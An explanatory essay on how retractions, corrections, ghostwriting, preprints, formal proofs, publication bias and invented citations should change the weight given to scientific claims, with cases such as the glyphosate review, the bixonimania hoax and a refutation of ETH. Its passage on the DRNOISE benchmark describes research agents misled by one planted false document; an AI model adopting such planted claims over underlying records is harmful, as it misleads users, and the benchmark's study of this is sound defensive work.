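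A correction can weaken a claim more than a retraction would. In 2018, researchers at Johns Hopkins reported in *JAMA* that a support programme for people with chronic lung disease had roughly halved their hospital admissions and emergency visits, but they had mixed up the codes for the two groups. The corrected paper, which replaced the original in 2019, reported about twice as many visits among patients in the programme. A reversed result has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the trial was one of two that supported the claim, the correction lowers the claim's probability from 90% to 50%, whereas deleting the trial would lower it to 75%.

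A notice often leaves unclear whether the data were real. Suppose a genuine trial would favour the claim 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false, which gives the ratio of 3, while a fabricated trial would always favour it. If a model gives the trial an even chance of being fabricated before looking at the result, a favourable result has a probability of 87.5% if the claim is true and 62.5% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.4, and the two-trial probability drops from 90% to about 81%, which is well over half the drop that a proven fabrication would cause.

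The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials by the same researcher may not be. If three of the five come from one team and the journal finds that the team invented one of them, a model should doubt the other two as well. Discarding all three leaves odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, instead of 98.8%. This happens often enough to matter. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* examines trials by 30 researchers who have each had between 33 and 221 papers retracted.

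### When later papers rest on the retracted one

Suppose now that only the first of five papers reports a trial, and the other four repeat its result. A model that treats all five as independent will be 99.6% confident before the first paper is retracted and 98.8% confident afterwards. The right figures are 75% and 50%, because there was only one piece of evidence.

The model therefore has to check what each later paper took from the retracted one. A paper that only cites it in the introduction is unaffected. If a cost forecast took its key number from the retracted trial, the forecast is no more reliable than that number. An experiment that started from the retracted finding but collected its own data still counts fully as evidence, and may be the best remaining reason to believe the claim.

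A meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial needs recalculating. Removing the trial could raise, lower or barely change the estimate, depending on how its result compares with the others. The retracted vinegar trial's result was close to the average in Castagna and colleagues' review, so removing it might change that average very little, although the estimate would be based on fewer patients. A model that can't get the data to recalculate should give the published figure with a note that it includes a retracted trial.

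### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this recalculation on a large scale in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They searched for systematic reviews that had pooled any of 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. They were able to reproduce the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses from the original data. They then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculations. The percentages below allow for some reviews contributing many meta-analyses.

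| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Most conclusions therefore held. In the typical meta-analysis, only one trial in six had been retracted. Results were more likely to change in meta-analyses with few trials, as expected from the odds calculation. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. In 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

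A change in statistical significance is often less serious than it sounds, because removing any trial leaves fewer patients, which can push a result across the conventional threshold even if the estimate hardly moves. A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by GPnotebook, found such a change in 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%). It covered only 50 reviews, so the difference from VITALITY's 16% could be due to chance.

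According to the database, 71% of the retracted trials had problems with their data. Removing retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.5% of meta-analyses that included trials with data problems and in 8.0% of the rest. This similarity is not very surprising, because Xu and colleagues removed every retracted trial, whatever the reason for its retraction. The study therefore measures how much reviews depend on retracted trials, which is not quite the same as how wrong the reviews were. If a journal retracted a sound trial over an authorship dispute, for example, the original meta-analysis may have given the better estimate.

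In some cases, retractions have removed or reversed a review's result. A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials and found that patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Journals later retracted 16 of the 19, and the other three showed no clear difference. All eight trials in the review that measured dizziness as a side effect of droperidol were also retracted, which left the review with no evidence on that question. In another review, four trials suggested that ACE inhibitors might help patients walk further. Two of the four were retracted, and the estimate from the other two was that patients on the drugs walked less far.

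Xu's team also traced 68 of the worst-affected reviews to 157 guidelines and similar documents. This doesn't mean that the advice in all 157 was wrong. The 2014 guideline that drew on the nausea review did not use its comparison of droperidol with granisetron, although it called the safety of such drugs "well established" based on meta-analyses. A Canadian fertility guideline advised against using letrozole's class of drugs alone for couples with unexplained infertility, because these drugs offered no benefit over an older one. Removing one retracted trial from a review behind that advice changed a slight, uncertain disadvantage in the number of mature egg follicles into a slight advantage. The advice could still be right, because more follicles don't necessarily lead to more births.

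Reviewers could have avoided some of these problems, because 38% of the 847 reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction. A model that finds a retracted trial in a review will therefore probably have to do the recalculation itself.

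### The glyphosate review

In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of research on the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Regulators including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the review in their assessments, according to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025).

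In 2017, a lawsuit over Roundup and cancer made public internal emails from Monsanto, the herbicide's manufacturer. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing" while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. Williams's college investigated and found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting. Bayer, which has since bought Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgments properly credited Monsanto's scientists. The acknowledgments credit Monsanto's staff with scientific support, but not with writing the text.

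The emails had little effect on how people used the review. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and the researcher Alexander Kaurov studied its citations and found it among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. Most papers citing it did not mention its origins. Oreskes and Kaurov write in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025) that government health bodies also kept citing it without caveats after 2017. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it. Defenders of the citation argued that the review had been peer-reviewed and not retracted. A model that relied only on a paper's formal status would also have cited the review without mentioning the ghostwriting.

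Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, told Retraction Watch that it was the first complaint he had received, and that the journal could have acted in 2017. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the investigation took a month and the retraction notice appeared in November. Two of the three authors had died, and the third, Williams, did not respond.

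Most of the notice concerns hidden authorship and possible undisclosed payments, but it also criticizes the review for basing its conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies and leaving out five other long-term animal studies, which were also unpublished. Van den Berg added that the retraction is not a judgment on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

If a company secretly helped to write up a trial, the measurements might still be sound. A review has no measurements of its own. It adds a judgement about which studies to include and how much to trust them, and readers accept that judgement because they think it is independent. Hidden company authorship therefore destroys most of a review's value, but it doesn't change the quality of the studies the review discusses.

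### Whether the safety claim depended on the review

Bayer argues that regulators did not depend on the paper. It cites a 2017 statement from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), quoted in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. EFSA said its experts had known about the authors' links to Monsanto, and that the review papers in question were only two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. In the earlier calculation, this is closer to losing one of many trials than to losing the only one.

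Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* disagree about how much the retraction matters. The chemist Oliver Jones says that one retraction does not affect the many other papers and official reviews that found glyphosate safe at the doses people encounter. But the toxicologist Ian Shaw points out that a 2016 report for New Zealand's regulator cited the retracted review and reached a similar conclusion, so the two are not fully independent. He thinks that glyphosate probably can cause cancer in humans, but that the risk from food residues is negligible and farm workers face a larger risk.

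Two other reviews that support glyphosate's safety, from 2013 and 2015, may matter more. The same Monsanto emails mention their authors, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating both papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Authors on both papers stand by their work, and one told Retraction Watch that his was not ghostwritten. If the publisher retracts them too, several reviews that seemed independent will turn out to share a hidden source. The original animal studies would still count, but a model should then give less weight to the number of reviews that agree.

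Other ghostwritten papers may never come to light. John Ioannidis of Stanford told AFP that they are very hard to find without going deep into court documents.

In July 2026, 66 researchers published a call to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call the retraction censorship and argue that the editor had no evidence of fraud or scientific error. They say that the review's authors had no access to the omitted studies and disclosed this, and that later expert panels with access reached similar conclusions.

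Their argument about the later panels is a good reason to think the review's conclusion may be right, but a weaker reason to restore the review, because readers still did not know who had written it. The signatories include people who have worked for chemical companies, and one of them led the 2015 paper now under investigation. Kaurov, Oreskes and their colleague Jason MacLean replied that the piece "defends a ghostwritten paper by citing additional ghostwritten papers". MacLean has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, so both sides have interests. Van den Berg has refused to reverse his decision.

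A model should keep its answer about the review separate from its answer about glyphosate. It should say that the journal retracted the review in 2025 because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit, and because its conclusions about cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies. It can add that Bayer and a group of toxicologists dispute the retraction. It should not cite the review as evidence that glyphosate is safe.

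The model should say that most regulators consider glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer when people use it as directed, while the WHO's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. They differ partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, whereas regulators estimate the risk at the doses people receive. The retraction makes one summary of the evidence unusable but doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. The model should also check for newer decisions. A US court had ordered the EPA to reconsider its finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer, and the agency's new decision was due in October 2026.

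### An error that may leave the result intact

In September 2024, *Science* published an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. In June 2026, the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had learned of problems that made some of their figures hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that their published code did not screen participants in the way the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset.

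The authors reported this to *Science* and sent it a corrected analysis. They say the new results match the old ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The journal was still evaluating the corrections when it published the warning, and it doesn't appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

The authors' assurance is some evidence for the claim, since they gave the journal their raw data and will be found out if they are wrong. The claim also has support from outside the paper. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Even if *Science* retracted the paper, the claim would still have more support than it had before the paper was published.

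Later work has also made the claim more precise. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots told to argue against the theory lowered belief in it, but those told to argue for it raised belief substantially. Three of the authors also wrote the 2024 paper, so this study is less independent than Nyhan's replication.

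A model asked about the original study should say that it is under an expression of concern, that the authors report the same main result after correcting their errors, and that the journal has not finished checking. It can still say with some confidence that a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It should state the 20% figure with less confidence until *Science* publishes the corrected analysis.

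### Who may declare a paper void

COPE's guidelines leave the decision to retract with the journal's editor, but editors don't all apply the same standard. Oppenlaender notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes computing research, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", so the same flaw could lead to a retraction at one publisher and a correction at another. Editors can also reinstate a retracted paper, but they rarely do. Oppenlaender's data include 98 reinstatements and 46,087 retractions.

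Governments have usually stayed out of retraction decisions. In 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called for the retraction of a Danish study of 1.2 million children that found no link between aluminium in vaccines and chronic disease. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said officials in Kennedy's position rarely make such requests, according to Nature's *RFK Jr demanded a vaccine study be retracted*. The editor of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Christine Laine, replied, "I see no reason for retraction", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *RFK Jr. Slapped Down by Medical Journal Over Vaccine Study Retraction Request*, and the study still stands.

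In June 2026, Kennedy took the opposite side, writing to the editor of *Toxicology Reports* to demand a full explanation for the retraction of a 2021 paper by Neil Miller, a critic of vaccines. The paper found that 75% of reported cases of sudden infant death occurred within a week of vaccination. Retraction Watch's *RFK Jr. has various stances on retractions. Critics say he’s ‘politicizing’ them* quotes the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who says he calls for retractions of work he finds "ideologically inconvenient" and objects to other retractions on the same basis. The law professor Dorit Reiss, quoted by Science-Based Medicine, says Kennedy has no regulatory authority over the journal.

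Kennedy's department answers that Americans have a right to know why journals remove papers, who decides and whether the standards are consistent. Rod Abhari, who studies the politicisation of science, thinks that Kennedy is biased but that his questions about the notice are fair. The notice refers to "expected temporal clustering of events independent of causality", which few parents would understand. It means the data came from people who chose to file a report, and people are more likely to report a death that follows soon after a vaccination. Reported deaths would therefore cluster after vaccination even if vaccines caused none of them. A model can explain this in two sentences, and a reader can then judge the retraction without trusting Kennedy or the editor.

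The same approach works when the authors object to a retraction. In May 2026, another journal retracted a 2010 study that had linked hepatitis B vaccination in newborn boys to a threefold increase in the odds of autism. Neither author agreed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *RFK Jr. questions retraction of study linking autism and vaccines* reports that the study included only 31 autism cases and overstated its conclusion by suggesting that the vaccine was the cause. Anyone can check the number of cases in the paper, and it made the estimate weak long before the retraction.

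Sometimes a notice gives too little information to judge how it affects the claim. In August 2026, Kennedy wrote to *Sage Open Medicine* about an expression of concern on a 2020 paper comparing the health of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. He has a clear conflict of interest, because one of the paper's authors, Brian Hooker, works for a group that Kennedy founded and wrote a book with him that discusses the paper at length. But Retraction Watch's *RFK Jr. questions another publisher on expression of concern* quotes the whole notice, which states only that the article is under investigation. COPE recommends that such notices give reasons. Until the journal does, a model can report the warning and any flaws it finds in the paper, but it can't tell from the notice which results are in doubt.

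## Weighing preprints, official reports and other work outside journals

Journals issue retractions and corrections for the articles they publish. A model also retrieves a lot of work that no journal has handled, such as preprints, agency reports, trial registrations, company papers and blog posts. Its developers can choose between three rules for this material:

- Count only peer-reviewed work.
- Count everything, but give each type of document a fixed weight, so that a journal article outweighs a preprint and a preprint outweighs a blog post.
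- Weigh each document by what the model can check in it, whatever its type.

The first two rules need only a label, so they are easy to apply and test. The third takes more work for each document, and someone has to decide what counts as a check.

### An invented disease

In 2024 a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to test whether language models would filter it out. They named it bixonimania, described it as sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens, and posted two blog articles and two preprints about it.

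The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section states that the whole paper and its 50 participants are made up, and that the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

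Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*. Some questions named bixonimania, but others asked only about eyelid discolouration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

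She attributes the result largely to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Common Crawl may explain later answers, but probably not the first ones, because developers take months to train and release a model. The team posted one preprint on 26 April 2024 and the other on 6 May. The April answers almost certainly came from live web search, and some may have relied on the blog posts alone.

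Bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, described 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In one sentence, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild ones 3.1, which could look like support for bixonimania, but only 11 patients had severe dark circles and nobody measured blue light.

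*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. For the 16 months before that, a model that counted only peer-reviewed work could have cited a journal article for a disease that does not exist. Giving each type of source a fixed weight would have worked no better. By the end of 2024, the total would have included two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, which looks like a small literature even though all of it goes back to one team. A model could have avoided the error by reading the preprints' methods section, which made clear that the disease was not real.

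Chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania, an invented disease, in 2025. Several gave corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026. These corrections are weak evidence that chatbots treat preprints more carefully, since a search for the name now returns articles about the hoax. Another test would need a new invented disease, which could mislead real patients. Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit that risk.

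### A proof that did not wait for a journal

The journals-only rule fails in the opposite direction in mathematics. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, each with three variables, can be met by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. Researchers then proved that many other problems are also hard if ETH is true.

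On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The theorist Lance Fortnow described the result two days later on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m conditions, the new algorithm takes

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The first factor grows too slowly to matter here. The exponent in the second is n times a constant times log log n / √log n, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

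No journal had reviewed the proof, and Fortnow had not verified it himself, but he thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". OpenAI had published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams had agreed to verify and study OpenAI's proof.

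Users of a model restricted to journals would have kept reading that most experts believe ETH, possibly for a year or more. Checking for retractions wouldn't have helped. A theorem that begins "if ETH is true" is correct whether or not ETH is true, so journals have no reason to retract the papers that assumed it.

A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with what the company announced. Stefan Szeider did this within a day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that still refutes ETH. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. A model should therefore tell users that ETH is false, but not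 that anyone can now solve 3-SAT faster in practice.

An announcement is worth comparing with the published result every time. After OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is true of the theorem in the Lean file, but the result OpenAI then published was narrower than its announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

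Assigning fixed weights by document type doesn't work well here either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). All were unreviewed company papers, so a rule based on type would trust them equally, even though only some came with Lean proofs.

The lack of a Lean proof is not a sign that a result is weak. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a well-known proof that relies on the fact that a computer can do a few simple operations quickly. He considered this too obvious to mention in his write-up for readers, but proving it in Lean takes a lot of work. After he drafted the post, OpenAI added a Lean proof for one of the major results that had lacked one. So a model would have to check each manuscript separately for a Lean proof, and check again later.

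### A wrong proof in a journal

Peer review failed badly on a closely related problem. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science*, a Springer Nature journal, published *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search*. The paper claims to prove a result stronger than P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. One of its authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. Eric Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, reports that the complexity theorists he knew on the journal's editorial board were unaware of the paper.

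The main theorem concerned problems with n variables that can each take d values. According to the theorem, solving them takes more than d^(cn) steps for every c below 1, even if each condition involves only two variables. But Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for that case two decades earlier, and it takes about d^(0.8n) steps. The paper's defenders objected that his algorithm uses too much memory, but Allender replied that the theorem sets no limit on memory.

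Allender and Williams asked the journal to retract the paper. The editor-in-chief refused because he had found no evidence of misconduct. In September 2025 the journal published their rebuttal, *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025), which argues that the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. A model that checked only for peer review and retraction would have accepted the paper. By searching for published criticism, it could have found a one-line explanation of how the paper contradicts Williams's algorithm.

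This was an extreme case, but careful refereeing is scarce in mathematics generally. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that many papers contain long, specialised proofs that few qualified people are willing to check. He assumes that a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. But he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated results and trusts their authors and other readers. For those results, years of use by other specialists are better evidence than the original referee reports.

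### Results that journals leave out

Peer review matters more in medicine and psychology because nobody can rerun a clinical trial the way a computer reruns a proof. But relying only on journals has another drawback in these fields, which is publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. Chauhan cites research in which the chance that researchers wrote up a study was 60 percentage points higher when it had a strong result than when it had a null one, and the chance of publication was 40 points higher. Many null results therefore disappeared before any editor saw them.

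Agency files can recover some of what is missing. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including trials they never publish. Erick Turner and colleagues used these files in a 2008 study of 74 antidepressant trials:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
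| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read only journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), while the FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the published trials made the effect look about a third larger. A model that excluded agency documents would correctly conclude that the drugs work but overestimate how well.

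Trial registries make it harder to hide a disappointing result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

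A model can search the registry for completed trials of the same treatment that have no published results. If it finds several, it should expect the true effect to be smaller than the published average, though it can't calculate how much smaller.

### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a measure of how much a literature overstates its successes. The null result gap, written Δ, is the share of hypotheses in the literature that papers present as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the study. For psychology, Chauhan calculates

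Δ = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

The 0.36 comes from a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and got a significant result in the same direction about 36% of the time. The 0.92 is the assumed share of published hypotheses that look successful.

Small changes in the method change the size of the gap. Of those 100 original studies, 97% reported significant results, which would make the gap 0.61. The project also used a looser test, whether the original effect fell within the repeat study's margin of error, and 47% passed. Subtracting 0.47 from Chauhan's 0.92 gives a gap of 0.45. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original finding false, because the repeat may have been too small or may have differed in some important detail. The studies also came from only three journals in a single year.

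Chauhan gives order-of-magnitude estimates of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These fields have unusually good records of repeated studies, so they may not represent science as a whole. Chauhan expects much smaller gaps in areas such as mathematics.

Some simple algebra shows another limitation. The true hypotheses that papers present as successful appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves

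Δ = P(presented as successful but false) − P(true but presented as unsuccessful)

A literature with many errors of both kinds could therefore have a gap of zero. The measure is useful as a warning about a whole field, but it doesn't identify which papers are wrong.

It does suggest a better starting point for a single psychology finding that nobody has repeated. A model that takes such papers at face value is far too confident. It could start at around 40% confidence, then adjust for the size of the study, whether it was registered in advance and any later attempts to repeat it. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that people have a limited supply of self-control and use it up. The early papers consistently reported the effect, but a large study across many laboratories in 2016 found little support for it. A model that retrieved only the early papers could recommend the idea based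 on peer-reviewed work that has not been retracted.

### How much a preprint changes before publication

Many preprints reach the same conclusion as their journal versions. Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared biology and medicine preprints with the published articles. The conclusions in the abstract changed for 17.2% of the COVID-19 preprints and 7.2% of the others, but most of the changes didn't alter the overall message.

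The comparison covers only preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020, so it leaves out work that journals rejected or took a long time to accept. Richard Abdill and Ran Blekhman (2019) found that about two thirds of the preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv before 2017 later appeared in journals. The remaining third may include much weaker work, although some authors never submit to a journal. A model should look for the journal version first. The lack of one after three years is a mild reason to doubt a preprint, but it is almost no reason to doubt one posted last month.

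### Invented citations and rising submissions

Language models sometimes invent plausible references, and some researchers leave them in their papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references to real work always fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources. The team therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since chatbots became common. These were the results for August 2025:

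| Collection | Contents | Invented references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science and law preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only references whose titles don't exist.

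The journal articles in PubMed Central had a slightly higher rate of invented references than the preprints on bioRxiv. Their subjects differ, so this doesn't show that peer review makes the problem worse, but peer review clearly doesn't solve it. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but don't audit reference lists, an estimated 78.8% got through. Government documents have the same problem. A May 2025 White House report on children's health cited several studies that do not exist.

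One invented reference doesn't make a paper's own data false, and most affected papers contain only a few, mixed in with real ones. But any claim that depends on an invented reference is unsupported, and a model should check the rest of the paper more carefully. A Google Scholar listing doesn't prove that a source exists, because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' references. A real reference that doesn't support the claim is a harder problem, because a title search can't detect the mismatch.

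The growing number of submissions makes screening harder. arXiv has rejected a rapidly rising share of manuscripts since late 2022, and by August 2025 the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But Zhao and colleagues conclude that submissions and invented references have both grown faster than moderation can handle. arXiv's moderation also doesn't cover work posted elsewhere, such as the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI put in a public code repository.

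### How research agents handle conflicting documents

Research agents are models that search repeatedly before they answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks built on fictional business records, found that one plausible false document is often enough to mislead them. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine certificate entries with delivery records. The researchers then add a short trade-magazine review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication, and run the task again.

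| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column covers only tasks the model solved without the false document. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved too few tasks for its results to mean much.

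GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, but it averaged 4.5 searches with the false document present, compared with 7.1 without it. When the researchers gave it the false document and all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. So it could usually work out the truth, but it often stopped searching too soon.

The researchers describe this mathematically. Suppose an agent has seen the false answer and needs m more searches to disprove it, and that before each search it has a probability s of stopping. It will give the false answer with probability

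1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 4, that is 59%, even if the agent never misreads a document. Allowing more searches doesn't help an agent that has already stopped.

Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific prompt that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67. That prompt warned the model about the exact trap in the test, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

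*DRNOISE* also tested whether the type of document matters. Among the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved, it switched to the false answer in 84% when the claim appeared in a trade review, 83% when it appeared in an official audit report, and 54% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. The model gave the forum post less weight but still followed it over the records more than half the time. The post was also worded more tentatively, which may explain some of the difference.

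A study by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) gave models web pages with conflicting answers to the same questions. The models favoured pages that closely matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references. Newer models may do better.

The *DRNOISE* tasks are harder than most scientific questions because the false document is the only one that answers the question directly. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. In science, reviews and guidelines often state the answer directly. The vinegar question is closer to the original tasks, since a news story may give the weight loss in its headline while the model has to piece together the retraction and the other trials.

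No published test seems to have given models the same text labelled once as a preprint and once as a journal article. Such a test would be easy to build, and it could also include a version with a flaw the model can check, such as a reference to a university that doesn't exist. If the label changes the model's answers more than the flaw does, the model is judging documents by type.

### Starting from the type, then checking

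Checking the document itself gives the right result for bixonimania, ETH and the wrong proof about exhaustive search. But a model can't confirm that a trial's patients existed, and it doesn't have time to check everything, so the type of document is a reasonable starting point, as long as what the checks find can outweigh it.

The odds calculation for retracted trials works here too. Suppose 80% of journal articles on some subject are right, compared with 60% of preprints. All figures here are invented for illustration. If 95% of right papers and 50% of wrong ones pass a weak check, passing it multiplies the odds that a paper is right by 1.9. A Lean proof might multiply those odds by 1,000 if someone has compared its statement with the paper's claim. A decisive failure, such as fictional participants disclosed in the methods section, might divide them by 500.

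| Result of the check | Journal article | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 80% | 60% |
| Passes a weak check | 88% | 74% |
| Passes a Lean check | 99.98% | 99.93% |
| Fails decisively | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The type matters a lot when there is no good check and hardly at all when there is one. This is why a model can accept an unreviewed proof within days but should be cautious about an unreviewed drug trial. The most useful checks depend on the document:

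- For a proof, find out whether a computer has checked it and whether the formal statement matches the claim.
- For a trial, look up its registration, compare the planned and reported outcomes, and test whether the numbers in its tables are possible.
- For an agency report, open the sources behind the main claim and see whether the agency had data that journals lack.
- For any document, confirm that the institution and the key references exist, and trace repeated claims back to their first source.

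The unregistered vinegar trial would have failed one of these checks on the day it appeared, 18 months before the journal retracted it.

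## Keeping answers current after training ends

A document can pass every check on the day it appears and still be superseded a few years later, usually without any notice.

A model may give outdated advice from memory, or it may receive the new advice and use only part of it. These failures need separate tests because a search tool can fix the first without fixing the second.

### Questions whose answers changed

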